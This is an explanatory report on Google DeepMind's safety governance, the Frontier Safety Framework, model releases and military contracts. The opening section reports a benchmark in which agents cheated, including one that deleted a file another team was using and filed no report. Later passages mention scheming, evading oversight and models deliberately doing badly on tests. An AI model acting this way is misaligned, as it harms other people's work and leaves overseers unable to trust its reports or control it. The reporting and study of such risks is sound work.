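| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not file a report. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Still, the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to blame on a few badly written scenarios.

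Neon was also easier to misuse than GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best model. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Neon and 1.4% of the time against Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%.

Google DeepMind's researchers had studied this kind of cheating for nine years before these results appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic could read most of what DeepMind published. So Google's low position probably has more to do with how it trained and checked each model than with a lack of research. Neon cheated far less often than 3.8 Flash, so Google can evidently build a model that cheats less. But Google released Hydrogen only six days before Neon, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often.

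## Who decides on safety at Google, 2018 to 2026

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind must approve each Gemini model before its release. The report does not name the forum's members.

Google and its laboratories have set up many other groups to review AI. Most can only advise, and everyone known to have the power to stop a release works for Alphabet or sits on its board.

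### The review bodies

After adopting its AI Principles in 2018, Google set up a three-stage review process. A small team made the first assessment, senior experts advised on harder cases, and a council of executives decided the hardest. That December, Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews and was holding back a general facial recognition service. The reviews could therefore stop a product, but the executives who made the final decisions also controlled the process. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was splitting up the team that made the first assessments.

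| Body | Known members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Ethics & Society, from 2017 | Researchers and outside fellows | None |
| AI Principles reviews, from 2018 | Staff, senior experts and executives | Could block a product |
| Advanced Technology Review Council, by 2021 | Mostly senior Google executives | Reviewed research and product plans; exact powers unknown |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs in 2025: Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its responsibility work | Reviews projects against the AI Principles and advises teams |
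| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg in 2025 | Recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Not public | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations to the board and management |
| Alphabet's board | Directors, including Page, Brin and Pichai | Can overrule management |

The councils led by Ibrahim and Legg may have more power than these descriptions suggest. In February 2025, Google DeepMind listed both councils among the bodies that could approve its plans for a model nearing a dangerous ability. The current policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell from it who has to approve those plans.

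Alphabet's board could order Pichai to withhold a model, but there is no public record of it doing so. Page and Brin together control most of the votes that elect the board.

The reorganisation of August 2026 put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development and of the laboratory that contains the Launch Review forum. Nusca (2026) describes the change as formalising Hassabis's shift away from daily management. In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis described Hassabis's continuing role in the laboratory as advising its leaders. Neither mentioned any of the review bodies.

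Hassabis had the same conflict of interest, because he was responsible for both building and releasing Gemini. But he had spent years asking for limits on Google's control of AI, and he has now given up the job in which he could most easily have delayed a model.

### The outside council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former US diplomat William Burns. Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, were also members. The council was to meet four times that year and advise Google on difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition.

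More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James, mainly because she opposed legal protections for transgender people. They argued that AI already tended to work worst for people who faced discrimination, and that her appointment showed Google did not take this seriously. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council.

Google had wanted a range of political views on the council, a reasonable aim for a company whose users hold many different opinions. James wrote in the Washington Post that she had wanted to help make AI more responsible and had met hostility instead. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

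The argument was almost entirely about who should sit on the council, since it had no powers to dispute. Google could have replaced one member or let the others decide, but it needed no one's consent to close an advisory group. The later AGI Futures Council draws its members from Google's management and Alphabet's board, which makes a public dispute of this kind less likely and gives outside critics no seat.

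### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google also had critics on its own staff. Gebru and Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, which studied the harm AI could do. In 2020 they wrote a paper on large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. They argued that training such models used a lot of energy, and that the models absorbed prejudices from collections of text too large to check. They also warned that people would mistake fluent text for understanding.

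That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Jeff Dean, who led Google Research, justified the demand by saying that the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, though Google required two weeks, and that it left out research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of their literature review.

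Gebru asked who had objected, and she set conditions for staying. She wrote that she would agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. She also emailed colleagues, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity and saying the work changed nothing. On 2 December, Google said it accepted her resignation immediately, citing her email to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her.

Her message raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the date and did not let her negotiate it. Dean's criticisms of the paper were ordinary academic ones that a revision could have addressed, so they don't explain why Google insisted on withdrawal. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021.

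About 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at Google, and promised to examine what had happened. Mitchell used a program to search her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired her in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and sex discrimination. A company can have good reasons to forbid copying confidential files, but the public evidence doesn't show whether Google would have fired a less critical employee for it.

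### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published a more formal policy in May 2024. The Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, abilities at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. The current version has five:

| Area | A model reaches the level if it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
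| Cyber attacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to do the same | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with the same result | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Has already helped AI progress accelerate substantially beyond past rates | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost | 4 |

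The security levels come from the research organisation RAND, apart from the "+", which stands for extra protection against insiders and well-funded non-government groups. The levels are meant to stop thieves from taking a model's weights and removing its safeguards.

Under the original framework, Google aimed to test its models whenever effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of further training. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more arithmetic, so a model trained with twice the arithmetic and three times the algorithmic efficiency would be due for a test. The current framework has no fixed interval. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, except for some small, low-risk trials. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the improvement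 could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Tying tests to releases is practical, because most outsiders gain access at release. But it leaves more to Google's judgement than testing on a schedule would.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model crosses that threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level, Google may raise the threshold instead. Once a model reaches the critical level, the laboratory must write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The unnamed governance function must accept that case before a full outside release.

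These rules don't require Google to stop training a dangerous model. Google can continue training it without a safety case, provided the weights are adequately secured. Internal use requires a safety case only if the model reaches the levels for AI research, and only for high-risk work such as automating that research.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
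| 2.0, February 2025 | Added deceptive alignment (scheming) and recommended security levels |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation and more oversight of internal use |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm, and stronger security for the three misuse levels |

The summaries of the first two versions draw on two entries in AGORA, a database of AI policies: *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* describes the changes in the third version.

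One of the new tracked levels covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. When a model reaches this level, Google must periodically assess the risk, including the risk from its own internal use. The new section on governance is a single paragraph that says responsibilities are "clearly defined" but doesn't define them. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but calls the governance section thin.

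A more serious weakness is that Google may take competitors into account. If another company's public model is as capable and less well protected, Google DeepMind can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This is sensible for a single release, because withholding the model would not stop people from using the other one. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the problem when it writes that some safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

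### From a test result to a release

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, is one example. Google DeepMind begins by imagining how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. For chemical and biological weapons, it drew on published research, case studies and expert opinion, and described its estimates of harm as "highly uncertain".

Google used hacking exercises to test Gemini 3 Pro's capacity for cyber attacks. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, which crossed the alert threshold, but none of 13 in a newer, harder set. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, so it could release the model without a safety case. After an earlier alert, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had tested more often and sped up work on safeguards.

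The harder tests were a reasonable next step, since nearly perfect scores on easier ones say little about how much further a model can go. But 13 challenges are not many. If a model could solve a fifth of such challenges, its chance of failing all 13 would still be

0.8¹³ = 5.5%.

An attacker can also make many attempts and step in when the model gets stuck. The final decision therefore depended on expert judgement as well as the score.

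Some of the evidence came from outside Google. The company gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from companies including Apollo Research. But in a filing published by the OECD, Google says only that it "may" bring in outside evaluators when it needs their expertise. Google decides whether to ask them, and they have no veto.

Google's reporting has become more detailed since then. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on outside testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. It also covers whether the model recognised the weapons tests and deliberately did badly on them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first gave Argon to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind programme,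 with fewer restrictions than ordinary users would have.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. At Seoul, Google had committed to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google described the release as experimental, and said that it had tested the model beforehand and that a card was "forthcoming".

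Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called it "meager". Google planned a fuller report only once per model family, and Bankston warned in Fortune that versions adapted for tasks such as coding might behave very differently from the original. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) confirmed that the full report would come after the models became "generally available", which happened in June.

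In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and say who had tested each model and when. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model. But it confirmed that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

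Google concluded that the model had not crossed the company's critical levels, according to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents. If that is correct, the delay probably did little direct harm. Still, "experimental" was a poor excuse, because the label does not make a model harder to misuse. For those three weeks, the public could not read about the tests and had to trust Google's account of them.

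Google has since published its model cards more promptly. In Google DeepMind's list, the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro are dated the day each model was released. Argon's card is dated 13 October 2026, the day Google opened the model to developers and subscribers, but selected users had already had access for 13 days. Carbon went to trusted defenders on 28 October, and the list still had no card for it on 5 November. Google now seems to publish a card when a model becomes generally available. This is better than its practice in early 2025, but the company still decides what counts as general availability.

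### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that an outside organisation should test the most powerful AI models. He based the idea on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The firms it oversees fund it, but it can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body would use technical benchmarks to decide which companies count as frontier laboratories. At first, those companies would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, update its tests as models improved, and work with developers to fix weaknesses before and after release. If the risks became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown.

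A company that delays a model on its own may lose customers to a less careful rival. Shared rules from a body covering every leading laboratory would reduce that risk, which a separate board for DeepMind could not do. Google's own framework already depends on other companies taking similar precautions. This may explain why someone who had told Mallaby that safety "isn't about governance structures" would support such a body.

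Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the proposal. Other people who share Hassabis's concern about the risks thought it far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once tests showed a model was dangerous. Aaron Scher doubted that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown. He also pointed out that a laboratory might take its greatest risks with models it used internally and never released. Connor Leahy, who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, did not want to let the industry regulate itself. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought the proposal was better than nothing, but he warned that companies might capture the regulator and said that AI would need an equivalent of the SEC as well as of FINRA.

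Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argued that AI was like other software and that existing laws and incentives were enough. The journalist Timothy Lee doubted Hassabis's claim that AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. If Lee is right, the case for a special regulator is weaker, but a model that doesn't transform the economy could still help with a biological attack.

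Armstrong's argument works best for harms that courts can remedy afterwards, such as a false statement about a business, and much less well for the severe harms in Google's framework, where compensation would come too late. Critics who want more are right that the voluntary stage is a serious weakness. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and "up to 30 days" could mean a single day. Early review would still have been an improvement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the British institute received only after the public did. But under a voluntary scheme Google would decide whether to submit its models, and Hassabis handed over the running of the laboratory to Kavukcuoglu within weeks of making the proposal.

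## Military and government contracts, from Project Maven to the 2026 Pentagon agreement

In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract after thousands of its employees objected. It then published a ban on AI weapons, which it later deleted. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, reportedly for any lawful purpose, although hundreds of employees had asked it not to.

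### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's software searched the footage for 38 kinds of object, such as vehicles, and marked them for a person to check. Google's cloud division supplied tools based on TensorFlow, the machine-learning library that Google Brain had released to the public.

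Google described its part in Project Maven as non-offensive, since the software only labelled pictures, but the labels could help the military choose what to attack. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes Maven as part of the Pentagon's targeting process.

In spring 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to announce in June that it would finish the contract but not renew it. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

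The condition on military use that DeepMind's founders had attached to their sale covered only DeepMind's technology, so Google's other employees had to obtain a separate promise from the company.

### The promises of 2018

Pichai published that promise, the AI Principles, a week after Google's decision on Maven. Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology that went against international law and human rights.

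Google's AI principles clearly forbade a missile guidance system and clearly allowed cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue, which Pichai listed as military work that Google would continue. Maven was a borderline case. Labelling drone footage injures nobody, but it could "directly facilitate" an injury if an analyst passes the label to someone planning an air strike. The clause against surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms was vaguer, because governments disagree about which norms they have accepted.

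Google's AI Principles influenced which contracts it bid for. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security approvals.

That July, DeepMind, its three founders and Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. They promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision, and not to support anyone else in doing so. The pledge had no means of enforcement, and it was much narrower than the 2014 condition because armies use AI for many other things.

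### Nimbus and the protests of 2024

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said the contract is not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, but Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, says it supplies advanced AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. The two accounts may be compatible, because a cloud customer decides what to run on the computers it rents. Google worried before signing that it could not control how Israel would use the service, according to internal documents that became public in 2025.

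Employees occupied Google offices in New York and California in April 2024 to protest against Nimbus. Google called the police and dismissed 28 people within days. The organisers put the eventual total at about 50. Google said that everyone it dismissed had helped disrupt its offices, but some of them denied this. In 2018, Google had responded to a much larger protest by giving up the Project Maven contract.

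About 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter the next month. It linked to reports that the Israeli military was using AI for surveillance and targeting, but did not name a particular conflict. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* says that the signatories wanted a new governance body and a review of how military customers used DeepMind's technology, and that Google took no decisive action. Time magazine reported that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had told staff in June that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance.

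Her answer probably described the laboratory's own projects correctly. But the employees were asking about the customers of Google's cloud division, which sold the laboratory's models.

### The new Principles

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika announced a new version of the AI Principles that no longer listed forbidden uses. They wrote that democracies should lead the global competition in AI. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Google still promised human oversight, testing, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it would now proceed wherever the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

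This is a reason to work with democratic governments, which the old Principles already allowed. It doesn't explain why Google had to remove the ban on weapons, unless Google expected to want work the ban prohibited. A more practical reason for removing it is that the old clause suited products with one main use. Gemini can summarise a catering budget or a list of targets, so its "principal purpose" does little to determine whether the ban applies.

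Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner points out in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed harm against benefit. But under the ban, someone who wanted a contract had to show that it was not for a weapon, whereas the new test lets them accept that it is and argue that the benefits are large enough.

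### Gemini enters the Pentagon

By May 2025, Google was offering Gemini for secret and top secret work on computers with no outside connection, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In 2018, a group of Google engineers refused to build this kind of isolation because it would help the company win sensitive military contracts.

That July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it blacked out. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Besides selling the military a model, Google would help shape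 the office's AI strategy, brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI, and teach seminars on using the technology responsibly.

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff access to Gemini. The site grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Google was the site's only AI provider until 31 August 2026, when the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

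### The agreement of April 2026

In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models on classified networks. Anthropic insisted on keeping contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred the government from using its services. A federal judge overturned that decision in August, but the Pentagon still planned to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

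OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, and Google signed one two months later. Google was still negotiating over safeguards in mid-April, according to the OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026).

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful government purpose" (leaked) | All lawful use, with exceptions that OpenAI describes as binding | Refused "all lawful use" |
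| Domestic mass surveillance | "Should not" happen (leaked) | OpenAI says the contract forbids it | Insisted on a ban |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight and control (leaked) | OpenAI says its technology may not direct them | Insisted on a ban |
| Safety filters | Google must help change them on request (leaked) | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | No agreement |
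| Veto over a lawful operation | None (leaked) | Not clear from the published terms | No agreement |

Google confirmed the deal on 28 April, according to The Next Web, and on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies whose technology it could put to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The more detailed terms come from a report by The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. By September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified agreement.

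Congress had not seen it either. In a July letter to Hegseth, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard.

If the leak is accurate, Google's contract is more permissive than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that OpenAI's contract appeared to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's did not. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

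### What a lawful purpose can include

The limits in Google's contract depend heavily on the word "appropriate". Suppose an AI system proposes 300 targets and an officer approves them all in an hour, at 12 seconds each. A human would have overseen every decision, and the Pentagon would judge whether that oversight was appropriate. Warren points out that no American law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

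American law also permits a great deal of surveillance. Agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and an AI model can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Legal experts told Fortune that this is currently lawful and amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

The clause on filters matters because Gemini normally refuses some requests. A military has good reasons to want changes, since a filter designed for the public might, for instance, block an analyst studying an enemy's chemical weapons. But the leaked clause, as Tom's Hardware describes it, has no exception for changes that Google considers dangerous. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes another clause, which denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

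Google may never learn about a use it would want to veto. Classified networks are cut off from its own, so by default its staff can't see what anyone asks Gemini to do. Contractual bans don't solve this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, The Intercept reports.

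### How Google defends the deal

Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, also defended the contract after employees protested. Google says it checks every public sector contract against its AI Principles and its rules on acceptable use.

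Some evidence suggests that these checks still work. In February 2026, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The reviewers knew what the drones were for, but they can't assess how a general model will be used when the customer chooses the uses later and in secret.

A better argument for the deal is that elected governments should decide how to defend a country. Voters can't remove Pichai, and a company with a veto over lawful operations would be making military policy. But this argument depends on someone outside the Pentagon being able to check what the Pentagon does, which is difficult when a senator can't read the contract. Google could also have accepted the government's right to decide and still declined to sell.

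### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the agreement. He thought Google would ignore another mass petition but might listen to someone it could hardly replace, so he turned to Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. In March, Dean voluntarily signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, although Google had said nothing publicly.

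The brief may have had some effect. The New York Times reported that month that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the employees' signatures added to their concern.

Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal that would have ruled out targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member review body to advise on contracts, with two seats for the cloud division. Pichai could have overruled it, but Google would have had to report any such decision to its AI staff in a yearly report. These demands were modest compared with the independent board that DeepMind's founders had once wanted.

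Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues reviewed it, but Turner says the senior staff never answered him. He learned of the deal late at night from a group chat, because Google had not announced it internally. He left on 9 June.

His account is one side of the story, and he can only infer what Dean and Hassabis did in private. He reasons that a serious threat to resign would have produced at least one binding restriction. That is plausible but far from certain, because the Pentagon had already shown with Anthropic that it would rather lose a supplier than accept such terms. (Dean left Google in August without publicly connecting his departure to the deal.)

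### Resignations and a union

Three days after Turner left, TechRadar reported that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android phone software, had resigned. The headline quotes his explanation, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026).

Two more Google DeepMind employees resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have little knowledge of how the Pentagon used its AI and no control over that use. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, objected to Google's work with both the American and Israeli militaries. She said her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which reproduces much of the BBC's report. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns and policies against retaliation.

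Other employees sought a formal say through a union. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at the London laboratory voted to seek recognition for their union and another, Unite. The vote passed with 98% support but covered only existing union members. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the members wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

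Talks with Google failed. On 12 November, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google had separately agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law.

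At the start of December, about 1,200 London employees expected to vote soon on union recognition, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Even a clear victory might not give them a say over military contracts. When British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it normally requires negotiation only on pay, hours and holidays. The employees would still have to persuade Google to discuss weapons.

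### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The 2018 protest was much larger than the 2026 one. In 2018, 4,000 employees signed the Maven petition, nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 Alphabet had that spring. About 600 had signed the 2026 letter when Google made its deal, and one researcher put the later total at around 1,000, or roughly half a percent of a workforce of about 190,000.

Google had also made protest harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs had made employees more worried about their jobs, and after the dismissals of 2024, they knew they could be fired for a sit-in. Some employees didn't know about the deal.

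The work had also changed since Maven, when Google needed engineers to adapt its tools for drone footage and they could refuse. Gemini was already finished and in use at the Pentagon, so Google could extend it to classified work without asking most of the people who had built it to do anything new.

Refusing had also become riskier. Anthropic's treatment showed that the government might punish a company for saying no, and Google had far more government business to protect. The money from Google's 2025 contract can't explain much of its decision to agree, since the $200 million ceiling was about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed. In 2018, keeping the Maven contract threatened Google's relations with its staff and dropping it did fairly little harm, but by 2026 refusing was probably the more harmful choice.

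### Whether Google broke the 2014 condition

It is harder to judge whether the signatories have kept the 2018 pledge. No public evidence shows Gemini operating an autonomous weapon, and a Google researcher told Fortune that such models are too large and slow to run on a drone. Turner argues that supplying a military that wants these weapons, with no power to refuse a use, amounts to supporting them. He is right if "support" is read broadly, but on a narrow reading the signatories have kept their word so far, although they have no way of checking this.

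The condition attached to DeepMind's sale was much wider. According to Hassabis, whom Turner quotes, the agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". By that standard, Google has broken the promise. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, and a soldier who uses it to order spare parts is using it for a military purpose. Google could reply that the condition covered the old DeepMind, not a laboratory that also includes Google Brain. That argument might succeed in court, depending on the contract, but it would mean that a reorganisation had cancelled the promise.

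It is still unknown whether the condition was ever legally binding. If it was, DeepMind's sellers, including Hassabis, were probably best placed to enforce it. None of the founders has publicly tried to. Hassabis helped announce the end of Google's wider ban on weapons and surveillance, and kept running the laboratory after the Pentagon deal. He appears to have abandoned the condition rather than failed to defend it. Employees who still wanted Google to keep the condition had no contract they could enforce.

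## Papers, open models, departures and the 2026 change of leadership

Employees who disliked Google's decisions could still leave and take what they knew with them. For most of the 2010s, Google made much of that knowledge public anyway by publishing its methods and releasing trained models. After ChatGPT came out, Google tried to keep more of its research private, but found it much easier to withhold papers than to keep employees from leaving.

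### From open publishing to six-month delays

Jeff Dean ran Google's research department like a university, and it published nearly 500 studies between 2019 and early 2023, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by Slashdot (2023). DeepMind was similarly open, presenting 47 papers at NeurIPS 2022, the field's largest conference, 35 of them with outside collaborators (DeepMind, 2022). Sifted cites an estimate that DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford.

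This openness made it easier to hire academics, whose reputations depend on work that other people can read and cite. A researcher could take a company salary and still return to a university later. But Google's competitors could read the papers too, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer.

In early 2023, Google told its researchers that it would share papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Hassabis had complained to Time that January about "freeloaders" who read other laboratories' research without contributing any.

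In April 2025, the Financial Times reported stricter publication rules at DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists there. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), papers on generative AI that Google considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers needed several people's approval to publish. One researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the laboratory publishing the transformer paper now.

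Sherwood News reported in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that the scientists also said Google had held back results in which its own models did badly, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is more worrying than a six-month embargo, which only delays publication, because if a company publishes only flattering comparisons, outsiders get a permanently distorted picture of its models.

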